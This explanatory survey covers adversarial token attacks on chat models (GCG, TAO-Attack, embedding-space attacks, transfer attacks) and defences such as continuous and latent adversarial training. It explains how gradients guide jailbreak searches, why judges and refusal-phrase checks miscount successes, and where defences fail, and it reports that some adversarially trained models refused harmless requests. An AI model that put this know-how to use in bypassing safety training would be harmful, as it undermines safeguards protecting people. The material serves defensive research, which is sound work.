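# Defending language models against adversarial token attacks by changing embeddings, gradients or token choice

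## Tokens, embeddings, gradients and the attacks that use them

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to comply anyway. People write many jailbreaks by hand, as role-play or pretexts. Since 2023, researchers have also found them reliably with programs that search for a string of text, usually gibberish, that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. Such a search is called an adversarial token attack. The best-known attacks of this kind decide which pieces of text to try next using the model's gradients, the same kind of quantity used to train it.

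The search compares a gradient with the vectors that represent words inside the model. A defender might therefore rearrange those vectors, change how the gradient lines up with them, or change which vectors reach the model.

### From text to vectors

A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens (words, parts of words and punctuation marks) from a fixed vocabulary and replaces each token with its number in that vocabulary. The model looks up each number in a table called the embedding matrix. Row v holds the token embedding of token v, a vector e_v that typically has thousands of coordinates in current models. (Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, use the transpose of this matrix, with one column per token.) The rest of the model works only with these vectors and outputs a probability for every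 possible next token.

The part after the lookup is continuous, so a slight change to an embedding shifts the probabilities slightly. The lookup itself is discrete, so someone who can only type text can reach only the vectors in the table. At each position, these are isolated points in a very large space, which has slowed attackers. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, tried two older optimisers, PEZ and GBDA, that recast the choice of tokens as a continuous problem. Neither produced an exact match with the harmful text it aimed for. Their own method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), produced 88 exact matches out of 100 on Vicuna, an open chat model. GCG has been the standard token attack for testing defences ever since.

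### What the gradient predicts

An attacker tries to minimize a loss, which is low when the model is likely to give the answer the attacker wants. The input gradient g at position i gives the rate at which the loss changes with each coordinate of the current embedding e_i. It points in the direction of steepest increase in the loss, so −g is the direction of steepest decrease.

Swapping the current token for a candidate v moves the embedding by the step e_v − e_i. If the loss were a perfectly even slope, the gradient would give the result of the swap exactly. It isn't, but the straight-line approximation (a first-order Taylor expansion) is a reasonable start:

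$$L(e_v) \approx L(e_i) + g\cdot(e_v - e_i)$$

The loss reduction that this predicts is the linear token score:

$$s_v = -g\cdot(e_v - e_i)$$

The term g·e_i is the same for every candidate at a given position, so an attacker can rank candidates by −g·e_v alone. Multiplying the embedding matrix by g once gives these values for the entire vocabulary. Without this shortcut, the attacker would have to run the model once per candidate token per position, which would take far too much computation.

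GCG uses the score only to shortlist token swaps. It then runs the model on a sample of the shortlisted swaps, measures their actual loss, keeps the best one and repeats the process. Zou and colleagues credit the gradient step to two earlier methods, HotFlip and AutoPrompt, and present GCG as a modest extension of AutoPrompt.

Why check the real loss at all? Because real tokens are not close together, and the approximation gets worse with distance. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, put a bound on the damage. If the slope of the loss never changes faster than some constant K, then

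$$L(e_v) \le L(e_i) - s_v + \tfrac{K}{2}\lVert e_v - e_i\rVert^2$$

so the possible error grows with the square of the step. (They assume such a K and do not estimate it for any model.) Their complaint about GCG is that its score mixes up two things, which separate if one writes it as

$$s_v = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert e_v - e_i\rVert\cos\theta_v$$

Here θ_v is the angle between the downhill direction −g and the step e_v − e_i. Its cosine is the gradient-embedding alignment, which runs from 1 (the step goes straight downhill) through 0 (sideways) to −1 (straight uphill).

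An invented example in two dimensions shows the difference. The vector −g has length 1 and points along the first axis. Candidate A requires the step (3, 4) and candidate B the step (2, 0). A scores 3 and B scores 2, so GCG ranks A higher. But A's alignment is only 0.6, while B's is 1, the maximum, and A's step is 2.5 times as long. With K = 0.2, the bound guarantees a loss reduction of 0.5 for A and 1.6 for B. Xu and colleagues built an attack that uses alignment first and the score second, and it beat GCG in their tests.

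### Three proposals and where they come from

Xu and colleagues test their attack against several existing defences but propose none of their own. In their conclusion, they leave to future work how the analysis of token choice might guide the design of defences, and in their ethics statement they add only the general aim of informing stronger ones. The three proposals therefore have to be put together from the formula and from other people's work.

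The first is to constrain the arrangement of the embeddings. Fu and Wang studied continuous adversarial training, which shifts the embeddings of harmful requests in the most damaging direction it finds and trains the model to refuse them anyway. For a much simplified transformer that solves regression problems, they proved an upper bound on the error under attack that depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space along each of its main directions. Very large and very small values both hurt, so they propose a training penalty on the spread of the singular values.

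An embedding matrix with more even singular values does not necessarily make GCG's search harder. Suppose every embedding e is replaced by Ae, where A is any invertible matrix, and the rest of the network undoes the change. The model then behaves exactly as before. The gradient becomes A⁻ᵀg and the step becomes A(e_v − e_i), so their product is unchanged, and every token keeps both its old score and its old real loss. A can therefore make all the singular values equal without affecting GCG. (A real transformer may be unable to undo A exactly, and the alignment, unlike the score, does change.) However, A does change the effect of moving an embedding by a fixed distance, which is what continuous adversarial training does. The singular values may well matter to that kind of training without mattering to a token search, so the two claims need separate evidence.

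The second proposal uses the TAO-Attack analysis to defend the model. If attackers benefit from candidates that lie along the downhill direction, a defender could train the model so that few real tokens lie there, or so that the gradient predicts the effect of a swap poorly. The danger is gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker but leaves the harmful inputs in place. An attacker may find another way to reach the strings that still get past the model's refusals.

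The third acts on the model's input and leaves the model unchanged. An operator can reject suspicious text, split it into different tokens, or disturb the token vectors just before the model processes them. This is the oldest of the three. In *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) already cite a benchmark of simple defences by Jain and colleagues from the same year, and infer from it that filtering may work better for language models than it did for image classifiers.

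### Who is attacking

All the formulas above assume the attacker can compute g, which requires the model's weights. Anyone can download the weights of open models such as Llama. Rearranged embeddings and altered gradients are part of those weights, so they remain in a downloaded copy and could in principle slow or mislead the search. An input filter is a separate program, so someone running a private copy can leave it out. They can also retrain the model until it stops refusing, which none of the three proposals addresses.

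Most users of commercial chatbots can only send text, so they cannot compute the model's gradients. They can still run the search on an open model and paste the resulting string into the closed one, which is called a transfer attack. In 2023, Zou and colleagues reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with such strings, 66% on Google's PaLM-2 and 2.1% on Claude. Those models are long out of date, but transfer attacks still matter for defence. Changing the target's gradients does not affect a search run elsewhere, so it helps only if the retrained model also happens to respond differently to the finished string. Changing the input is a far better defence here, because the operator controls how text reaches the model, and a string that depends on exact tokens may not survive a change to them. The same applies when an attacker has the weights of an open model but wants to break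 someone else's hosted copy of it.

The strongest attacker skips the vocabulary and feeds the model arbitrary embedding vectors. Schwinn and colleagues note that this embedding-space attack needs full access to the model and produces vectors that correspond to no words, so it can't be used through a text-only interface. The vectors also don't transfer directly to a model with a different embedding space. Against Llama-2-7b-chat, their attack triggered the start of a compliant answer to every request in the test set, after fewer than nine forward and backward passes on average. By their account, this is several orders of magnitude faster than searching over tokens. Spacing the real tokens' embeddings differently can't stop the attack, because it doesn't need real tokens, and changing the tokens doesn't help because the attacker alters the embeddings after that step. Making the gradients harder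 to use might slow the attack. The other option is a model that still refuses when an attacker changes its embeddings, which is the aim of continuous adversarial training, but Schwinn and colleagues doubted that anyone could protect open models this way at all.

A defence must also withstand adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) object that researchers usually test defences on fixed lists of attack strings, or with weak searches that weren't designed for the defence being tested. Schwinn and colleagues recall that later evaluations found most earlier defences for neural networks to be flawed, often by using standard attacks that already existed when the defence came out. They also bypassed a certified defence that appeared a month after GCG. Its guarantee assumed that the request itself would look harmful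 to a checking model, so they used one that did not.

### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains an answer judged harmful. This rate depends heavily on how answers are judged.

The simplest way to judge an attack is to search the reply for refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". If it contains none, the attack counts as a success. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, traces the practice to early studies, including GCG, and calls it a weak proxy because a reply can avoid an explicit refusal and still be useless to the attacker. Evasive, off-topic and nonsensical replies all count as successes if they contain none of the listed phrases.

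Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, scored GCG attacks with both a phrase list and GPT-4o as judge. On a small Qwen model, the attack success rate was 93.3% by the phrase list and 62.6% by GPT-4o. On a small Llama model, it was 68.7% and 39.9%. The stricter judge therefore lowered the measured success rate by about a third on Qwen and two fifths on Llama. The phrase list failed completely on a third model, GPT-OSS-20B, because the model's written-out reasoning rarely contains the stock phrases. Tan and colleagues work for a company, Hydrox AI, and GPT-4o also makes mistakes, but these factors are not enough to explain a difference of about thirty points on both Qwen and Llama.

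The phrase list is still used because it is free to use. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) uses thirty phrases as its main measure for about 215,000 replies, with a language model as second judge, and notes that the list may miss implicit refusals. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) also describes a phrase list, alongside a GPT-4 judge that accepts only replies scoring ten out of ten. In one of the most careful procedures in this literature, Xu and colleagues use the phrases only as a first filter, followed by GPT-4 Turbo and then a human reader.

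Language-model judges are better, but how much better depends on the judge. Mu compared six automated evaluators with human labels on two sets of replies. The best, JADES, splits the harmful request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It wrongly reported success for 5.8% of the failed attacks in one set and 3.9% in the other. The judge from JailbreakBench, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the set without plain refusals, human labellers had rejected more than a third of the successes it reported. Each set came from a team that had also proposed one of the six judges, which could favour that judge, but JADES also came first on the other team's set.

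*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports worse results, with judges performing close to chance on attacked models. Its human labellers saw only replies that one automated judge had already marked as harmful, so the result applies to those replies, not to replies in general. But those replies determine the reported success rate, and attacks that generate thousands of replies and keep the one a judge scores highest benefit most from the judge's mistakes.

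Besides overstating how well attacks work, a judge's errors can distort comparisons of a model before and after a defence. The comparison would still hold if the judge overstated every attack by the same amount, but a defence that retrains the model or garbles its input also changes how the model writes, which can change the judge's errors. For example, a judge based on a list of refusal phrases can pass a model as safe when it has learned to open with an apology and then answers anyway. It can also count harmless rambling in response to a garbled prompt as a successful attack.

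## What measurements of trained models show

The three proposals assume that, in existing models, the input gradient is a good guide to which token swaps will help an attack, and that the inputs which break a model lie in a region a defender can block. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly while trying to build better attacks. They report correlations and comparisons between attacks, usually on unmodified models. None of them rearranged a model's embeddings or changed its gradients as a defence, so their results are only indirect evidence about the proposals.

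### How well the gradient predicts a swap

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024) argue in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* that the main obstacle to token attacks is the gap between the gradient and the real effect of replacing a token. Part of their evidence is that GCG has to test hundreds of swaps at every step. If the linear token score were accurate, an attacker could take the top-scoring swap without testing it.

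Li, Guo and colleagues then tried to correct the gradient. Each block in a transformer adds a module's output to the block's input, which bypasses the module through a skip connection. The gradient flows back along both routes. When they scaled down the part that comes through the modules, GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 38% to 62% over 100 harmful requests. A second correction brought it to 68%. Scaling down the part from the skip connections instead reduced the success rate to zero.

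In most blocks, the two parts of the gradient pointed in partly opposite directions, and the team concludes that the skip-connection part better predicts how replacing a token changes the loss. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect, because they judge the gradient mainly by the attack's success, and changing the gradient can help the search for other reasons. They also found that replacing a skip connection's contents with those from an altered prompt affects the loss much more than replacing a module's output. This is less informative than it looks, because the skip connection carries everything the earlier blocks computed.

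An attacker who has the weights can choose how to compute the gradient and discard a misleading part of it. A defence that makes the standard gradient misleading may therefore still leave the attacker a useful one.

*Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how well linear scores predict the real loss. At ten points in a search for a one-token suffix, it took the 64 tokens with the highest linear scores, ran the model on each, and compared the predicted ranking with the ranking by real loss. It used the concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for none and −1 for a reversed order. If both rankings run from 1 to 64, this is the same as an ordinary rank correlation. The coefficient was 0.044, which is indistinguishable from zero, since chance alone would typically produce about 0.04 in either direction with 640 pairs. Penalising tokens far from the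 current one raised it to 0.285, as one would expect if the error in the linear scores grows with the length of the step.

The figure of 0.044 covers only tokens that the gradient had already picked out, so it does not show that the gradient is useless. The gradient may be good at separating 64 promising tokens from the tens of thousands of others but bad at ordering those 64. Similarly, exam marks may hardly predict grades at a university that admits only the top scorers, even if the applicants it rejected would have done far worse. Testing whether the gradient separates tokens well would require running the model on randomly chosen tokens too, and *Faster-GCG* reports no such comparison. The figure also appears to come from a single run, and real attacks use suffixes much longer than one token.

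The paper's other experiments give an idea of what better ranking is worth. On Llama-2-7B, adding the distance penalty to a version of the attack that already had the team's other two improvements raised the success rate from 59.2% to 66.0%. Plain GCG made almost the same gain, from 58.2% to 65.5%, by testing eight times as many swaps per step. That took 49 minutes instead of 7 on one consumer graphics card. On this model, then, the extra accuracy saved the attacker about 40 minutes of cheap computing per request. (These rates are averages of graded scores from two judge models, using the best of ten strings for each request, so they are not comparable with rates from stricter procedures.)

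### Does alignment matter?

The second proposal could target either accuracy or alignment, which are different properties. Xu and colleagues isolated alignment by replacing GCG's ranking with their own, which puts direction first, and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. GCG's success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat rose from 55% to 65%, and its average number of iterations fell by 12%. The same change to I-GCG, a stronger attack, raised its success rate from 65% to 75% and reduced its average number of iterations by 15%.

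They do not state how many prompts this test used, but all its success rates are multiples of 5%, and another test with the same set-up used 20 prompts. If this one did too, each ten-point gain is two prompts. If the ranking made no difference and two prompts changed outcome by luck, both would change in the same direction half the time. The drop in iterations makes a small real effect more likely, but the test is far too small to measure its size.

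Most of the attack's advantage came from changing what the search optimises, which raised the success rate from 65% to 100% in the same series of tests. Xu and colleagues report success rates and iteration counts but not the cosines. A defender who wanted to reduce alignment would first need to know how well aligned the useful tokens are.

A retest by the *Faster-GCG* team makes the effect look even smaller. The complete TAO-Attack and plain GCG, run with the same budget on five models, averaged 66.7% and 65.8%. TAO-Attack was well ahead on Llama-2-7B (68.9% against 58.2%) but behind on Llama-3.1-8B (56.6% against 64.5%). On a second set of requests, run on four of the models, it led by 58.5% to 53.4% overall and was also ahead on Llama-3.1-8B. The *Faster-GCG* team has a rival attack to promote and used a smaller budget than Xu and colleagues. Still, a strong effect of alignment should not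 change sign on the same model when the requests change. The clearest support for a strong effect comes from Llama-2, a model from 2023.

Xu and colleagues did attack some defended models. Two of the defences, prompt adversarial tuning (PAT) and robust prompt optimization (RPO), add protective text to the prompt. TAO-Attack succeeded on 80% of requests against PAT and 92% against RPO, while I-GCG succeeded on 60% and 86% with nearly twice as many iterations. The attacks differ in their objectives as well as their rankings, so the comparison provides little evidence about alignment. It does show that both attacks succeeded on most requests despite these defences.

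RPO did much better in *Faster-GCG*, where it cut GCG's success on Llama-2-7B from 58.2% to 31.0% and the improved attack's from 66.0% to 34.2%. The results probably differ because Xu and colleagues' attack adapted to the defence and the attacks in *Faster-GCG* did not. Xu and colleagues count the iterations needed to break each defence, which implies that their search ran with the defence in place. *Faster-GCG* says that an adaptive attack might recover the lost success, which suggests that its own attacks did not adapt. The two papers also use different judges.

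### Searching with worse gradients, or without any

Giving GCG a less accurate gradient tests more directly how much accuracy matters. Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) did this to save time in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*. Computing a gradient requires a backward pass through the model, so they trained a linear formula to predict the gradient from the model's internal activations. GCG then used the predicted gradient to draw up its shortlist and, as usual, the real loss to choose from it. As a baseline, they also tried suffixes of random tokens, with no search. The requests came from two public collections, HarmBench and JailbreakBench.

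| Model and requests | Random suffix | Predicted gradient | Exact gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 50.9% | 49.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 69.0% | 60.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 19.4% | 17.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradient did as well as the exact one, within the margin of error, and far better than random text. On a third model, Qwen3-4B, attacks using the two kinds of gradient succeeded 4.4% and 5.0% of the time on HarmBench, and no attack succeeded on JailbreakBench.

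In a separate test, where the attack moved embeddings directly, the predictions had a cosine of between 0.33 and 0.43 with the exact gradient, so they were roughly 65 to 70 degrees off. They were inaccurate but much better than random guesses, since two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions have a cosine close to zero. The token attack used a different predictor, for which the paper gives no cosine.

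Poor gradient predictions weakened attacks that moved the embeddings directly much more than they weakened GCG. With ten steps, embedding attacks using the exact gradient succeeded on 72.1% of the HarmBench requests against Qwen2.5-3B, and those using the predicted gradient succeeded on 18.7%. On Llama-2-7B the rates were 49.3% and 15.4%. Ciosek and colleagues suspect that errors build up from step to step. GCG is partly protected because it measures the real loss before accepting a swap. A defence that degrades gradients might therefore hinder embedding-space attacks more than token attacks. Most operators need the reverse, since their users can only send text.

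Even for direct attacks on the embeddings, how closely a predictor matches the exact gradient is a poor guide to how often the attack succeeds. In a one-step attack on Qwen2.5-3B with the HarmBench requests, the exact gradient succeeded 6.1% of the time. A predictor with a cosine similarity of 0.39 to the exact gradient reached 12.6%, and one with a similarity of 0.33 reached 20.7%. Training the predictors on gradients scaled to the same length for every token may have helped, since it could spread the change more evenly over the prompt. Here again, the exact gradient, which describes the effect of an infinitesimal change, was not the best guide to a finite step.

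The table's results come from a short search. Exact-gradient GCG reached only 5.0% on Qwen3-4B, whereas *Faster-GCG* reports 47.7% for GCG on the same model, using different requests and scoring. A longer search might reveal a difference between good and bad gradients. The random baseline does no searching, so comparison with it does not show what the gradient contributes. The table lacks a control that proposes random tokens and then checks their real loss, as GCG does with its shortlist.

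Attacks that don't use gradients give some idea of how well attackers could do if a defence made gradients useless. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm to vary and select readable prompts. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, it did about as well as GCG on Vicuna (100% against 98%) and Mistral (96% against 92%), but only half as well on Llama-2 (26% against 54%). PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request based on the target's replies. Across the five models in *Faster-GCG*, PAIR averaged 67.4% and GCG averaged 65.8%. GCG did better on Llama-2-7B and much better on Qwen3.5-4B (77.9% against 47.0%), while PAIR did better on the other three. So gradients give the attacker an advantage on some models. But PAIR does not search over tokens, so a defence could block GCG completely without affecting PAIR.

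These results are discouraging for a defence that only makes gradients less accurate. GCG already works with a shortlist whose order is close to random, and it was not measurably less effective when a linear formula supplied the gradient. Unless the defender degrades the gradient so much that the shortlist holds no more useful tokens than a random draw, the attacker can make up for much of the damage by testing more swaps.

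An attacker could also take gradients from another model. This now works poorly between unrelated models. Strings that the *Faster-GCG* attack found on Qwen3.5-4B succeeded 5.6% of the time on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, 0.6% on OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and 21.5% on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. But if someone makes a defended model by retraining an open one, the attacker can usually download the original. Those two models would have far more in common than Qwen and Gemini, and strings found on the original may well work on the defended model.

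The experiments do not rule out a defence that makes the gradient systematically misleading instead of just inaccurate, though this would still be gradient masking. If training pushed the useful tokens out of the shortlist, an attacker could not recover them by checking the real loss of the remaining tokens. A predictor fitted to the misleading gradients would also reproduce the error.

### Where attack inputs lie

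Every token in a GCG suffix has an ordinary row in the embedding matrix, and only the combination of tokens is unusual. A study of where such suffixes lie therefore has to examine the model's representation of the whole sequence.

In *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023) studied universal triggers in the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 117 million parameters. These triggers are short, mostly nonsensical strings that make a model produce a certain kind of text whatever else is in the input. They are related to GCG suffixes but predate them. The researchers conjectured that a trigger acts like a single vector in the region that represents its target text, so that the model in effect processes a meaningful harmful input instead of gibberish.

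To test this, they collected ten groups of sentences, including variants of a trigger for racist text, the text that the trigger had been optimised to produce, other racist text, and harmless sentences on various subjects. They took the vectors from GPT-2's final layer, averaged them over each sentence, and reduced the 768-dimensional averages with UMAP, a method designed to keep neighbouring points together. The triggers appeared among the racist sentences. On average, they were also closer to those sentences than to the other groups when the team used four measures of distance and kept as many as 250 dimensions. Triggers for Flat Earth and anti-vaccination text were also close to their targets.

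Shared subject matter is a simpler explanation for much of this, because sentences about the same subject tend to end up close together whether or not they work as attacks. The racist trigger ends with the name of a racial group, and three of its four variants differ only in which group they name. The other two triggers also contain words about their topics. Their results fit this explanation, since they were also near sentences that supported vaccination or rejected a flat Earth, and the text they produced sometimes took that side.

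In a separate experiment, Subhash and colleagues put the four words of the racist trigger in all 24 possible orders, and only six produced coherent racist output. Comparing those six with the other 18 would have been a better test of the conjecture, because all 24 contain the same words. The conjecture would have real support if the six lay closer to the target text, but the team did not make this comparison. They describe their evidence as initial and warn that reducing the dimensions may give an incomplete picture.

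The choice of layer matters more for the first proposal, which concerns the input embeddings, whereas the final layer shows where a sequence ends up after all the model's processing. Even if Subhash and colleagues are right, many arrangements of the input embeddings could lead to the same region in the final layer. GPT-2 was also not trained to refuse harmful requests, so their triggers did not have to overcome refusal training.

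Embedding-space attacks give a clearer view of the input itself because they are not limited to the rows of the embedding matrix. In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) appended freely optimised vectors, with no limit on their size, to harmful requests. They counted an attack as successful if any attempt during the optimisation worked. By that measure, one added vector succeeded on 99.4% of requests for Vicuna and on all of them for the other models. This generous counting affects the rates, as does the use of refusal phrases to judge many of the replies. On Llama-2, the rate was 68.5% when the team counted only the first reply that began as intended. For most of the models, though, a separate classifier also rated the replies as significantly more toxic under attack.

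The vectors also worked on requests they had not been optimised for. When the team optimised one attack on half of the requests and tested it on the rest, it succeeded at some point on nearly all of them, for every model. Strings of real tokens can also work across many requests. Li, Guo and colleagues report success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat of 26.7% for GCG's universal suffixes and 60.3% for those from their improved search. But a token attack has far fewer vectors to choose from. The vocabulary provides some tens of thousands of fixed vectors at each position, and most of the vectors that would work are not among them.

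With no limit on size, the optimisation can move the vectors far from every ordinary embedding. Such an attack may mainly show how a model behaves on inputs unlike any in its training data, and a model could fail against it yet withstand every string of real tokens.

Harmful inputs exist much closer to ordinary embeddings as well. Ciosek and colleagues tested attacks that moved a request's embeddings directly, but only within a fixed distance of the original. With exact gradients and ten steps, these attacks succeeded on 72.1% of the requests that Qwen2.5-3B had at first refused, 49.3% for Llama-2-7B and 35.6% for Qwen3-4B. A token attack could not use the shifted vectors, but the results show that a model can refuse a request and yet comply when the request's embeddings are shifted slightly. Continuous adversarial training tries to remove this weakness.

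## Experiments that train models on perturbed embeddings

Continuous adversarial training (CAT) trains a model on examples from an embedding-space attack, without any GCG suffixes. Only experiments can show whether the model also learns to resist those suffixes.

### The training step by step

Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer y⁻ that the developer wants to prevent, and a safe answer y⁺, usually a short refusal. Let E(x) be the embeddings of the request's n tokens. An inner search looks for shifts δ, one per token, that make the harmful answer as likely as possible:

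$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta_1\rVert,\dots,\lVert\delta_n\rVert\,\le\,\varepsilon}\ \log p_\theta(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta)$$

Here θ is the model's weights and ε is the perturbation radius, the greatest distance any one embedding may move. The search takes several gradient steps and pulls back any embedding that has moved farther than ε.

The outer step keeps these shifts fixed and adjusts the weights. In a form close to the one Fu and Wang use, the whole objective is

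$$\min_\theta\ -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(y^+\mid E(x)+\delta^*)-\log p_\theta(y^-\mid E(x)+\delta^*)\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[\log p_\theta(a\mid u)\big]$$

The first average is over harmful requests and rewards the model for making the safe answer more likely and the harmful answer less likely on the shifted input. The second is over ordinary requests u with good answers a, and α sets the balance between the two averages. Without the ordinary requests, the model could satisfy the objective by refusing everything. The search for shifts restarts after each update because the old shifts may no longer work on the updated model.

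Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, introduced this method for chat models. They found that the penalty on the harmful answer tends to dominate the loss, because an answer's log-probability has no lower bound. When training pushed it very low, models stopped answering harmless requests too. The team therefore set a threshold beyond which further progress on either answer has almost no effect on the loss. They also tried an older form of the penalty, log(1 − p), which levels off by itself, but no model they trained with it was both robust and useful.

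CAT sets the radius of its perturbations as a fraction of the average embedding length. The main text gives 5% to 10%, though the list of settings gives 30% for two of the CAT models. Even 30% is small, since two embeddings of equal length at right angles to each other are 1.4 lengths apart. The shifted vectors therefore probably stay much closer to the original token than to any other. A GCG suffix also adds new tokens, whereas CAT only shifts the embeddings of tokens already there. Any protection against GCG therefore comes from generalising to inputs outside the range that CAT trains on.

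CAT needs little compute because it adjusts embeddings directly instead of searching over tokens. Each step updates all the embeddings at once with one forward and one backward pass through the model, so ten steps take 20 passes. The main alternative at the time was R2D2, a method by Mazeika and colleagues that trains on real GCG strings. R2D2 reduces the work by keeping a pool of strings and improving them a little at a time, but each improvement still takes about 2,570 passes per string because GCG tests many token swaps.

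Xhonneux and colleagues report a saving of 299 times over the whole training run for a variant of CAT. Their own counts imply about 700 times for CAT itself (234,000 passes against 165.6 million for R2D2). A factor of ten comes from training on fewer attacked requests, about 6,200 for CAT against 64,000 for R2D2, rather than from the faster search. For a single attacked request, the saving is a factor of 128.

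### From shifted embeddings to real attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five open chat models with 2 to 7 billion parameters: Gemma, Phi-3-mini, Mistral, Zephyr and Llama-2. They froze the original weights and trained small matrices added to them. They then attacked each model on the first 40 requests of HarmBench's test set and judged the replies with HarmBench's classifier.

Across the five models, GCG succeeded on 120 of 200 requests (60%) before CAT and 15 (7.5%) afterwards. The paper's figure and appendix differ on a few entries, including those for Zephyr, but not by enough to change the overall result. The rates for individual models are rough because each was tested on only 40 requests. Even a model that resisted all 40 could have a true failure rate of up to about 7%.

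PAIR, the rewriting attack, lost much less of its effectiveness. On the four models other than Llama-2, its success rate fell from 61% to 36%, and most of that fall came from Zephyr. The rate stayed at 40% on Phi-3-mini and fell only from 90% to 77.5% on Mistral. This would be expected if CAT teaches a model to recognise a harmful request despite small disturbances to its embeddings. A GCG suffix leaves the request intact and adds gibberish, while PAIR replaces the request with different sentences, whose embeddings may have little in common with the original's.

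A control experiment suggests that the protection comes from the shifted embeddings and that ordinary safety training on the same harmful requests doesn't fully explain it. When the team trained Gemma and Phi-3-mini with the variant's loss but without shifts, GCG succeeded on one fewer request on Gemma and one more on Phi-3-mini. Training with shifts cut GCG's success rate on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, even when the search for the shifts took one step instead of ten.

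The team also reports a correlation of 0.99 between how well a model resists shifted embeddings and how well it resists GCG, and suggests using the embedding attack, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for GCG. But the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four data points, all versions of Gemma trained with different radii. If a larger radius makes a model refuse more of everything, both kinds of resistance will rise together whether or not one is a good guide to the other.

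CAT did make models refuse more often. The team wrote 40 harmless requests, such as asking for a story or a cake recipe, in the same commanding style as HarmBench's harmful ones. After CAT, Phi-3-mini answered 65% of them, down from 97.5%, while the other four models still answered at least 95%. A Zephyr-type model trained with R2D2 answered only 42.5%. On multiple-choice exam questions asked through the chat interface, which look nothing like the harmful requests, CAT made Phi-3-mini and Mistral refuse only 20 of 5,700, while the Zephyr-type model refused 217.

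The models had partly learned to react to the commanding style of the harmful requests. When the team rephrased the requests politely and used no attack, the CAT version of Mistral complied with 15% of them and that of Phi-3-mini with 10%. These figures may be too low, because the team noticed several harmful replies that the classifier had marked as safe. They are still well below the rates for the same models without CAT (42.5% and 25%), so CAT had taught the models to react to more than the style. CAT also lowered the quality of every model's conversation, with losses on MT-Bench, a test scored out of ten, ranging from 0.2 points for Llama-2 to 1.8 for Zephyr.

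The variant, called CAPO, doesn't use ordinary requests in training. It trains the model to raise the odds of the safe answer over the harmful one by a fixed factor relative to the original model, about seven with the usual setting. Because the objective doesn't reward improvement beyond that target, the model is less likely to drift into refusing everything.

CAPO did much better against PAIR, whose success rate fell from 40% to zero on Phi-3-mini. On Mistral, it fell from 90% to 7.5%, according to the NeurIPS version of Xhonneux and colleagues' paper, the only version that gives CAPO results for that model. But the CAPO-trained Mistral answered only 64% of the harmless requests, so some of its resistance to PAIR may come from a general tendency to refuse. Such a tendency can't fully explain CAPO's resistance to PAIR, since on Phi-3-mini CAPO beat CAT both at resisting PAIR and at answering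 harmless requests.

CAT cut the success rate of two further attacks on Phi-3-mini to zero, but both results need careful interpretation. The first attack fills the prompt with 64 examples of compliance before making the harmful request, and it succeeded on 85% of requests to the original model. Xhonneux and colleagues judged the replies to this attack by hand because some were so far from human language that they confused the classifier. Nonsense replies are safe, but a model that produces them has not really learned to refuse. The second, an adaptive attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues, had a 100% success rate before CAT. Xhonneux and colleagues ran it with the published commands, so it had not been adapted to CAT.

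In a final check, an embedding attack with no limit on distance broke every model, so CAT does not stop an attacker who has the weights. The result is also reassuring, because the attack followed the model's gradients and should have got stuck if CAT worked by gradient masking.

### Hidden layers and real jailbreak prompts

Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues and then Sheshadri and colleagues developed in 2024, perturbs the model's hidden vectors instead of its embeddings. The developer runs the request through the first few layers, shifts the resulting vectors within a fixed radius, and passes them to the remaining layers. The same procedure applied to the embeddings would be CAT. Casper and colleagues looked for shifts that made the model's answer worse in any way, while Sheshadri and colleagues looked for shifts that led to a particular harmful behaviour, as CAT does.

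Perturbing a hidden layer is attractive because a small shift there can represent a large change in the text. Two paraphrases of a request may have different embeddings but similar hidden vectors, so training around one hidden vector could cover the other. This assumes that shifts within a fixed radius of a hidden vector correspond to such changes in the text.

He, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared latent adversarial training directly with CAT in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*. They used models that classify film reviews as positive or negative, and counted an attack as successful if it changed a correct label. GCG succeeded 97% to 99% of the time on three undefended models. After latent adversarial training it succeeded 2%, 10% and 14% of the time, and after CAT 8%, 35% and 19%. Latent training defended better on all three models,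 though its accuracy on ordinary reviews was two to three percentage points lower than CAT's. But it updated all the model's weights while CAT updated less than 1% as many, so its advantage may not come from applying the perturbation deeper in the model.

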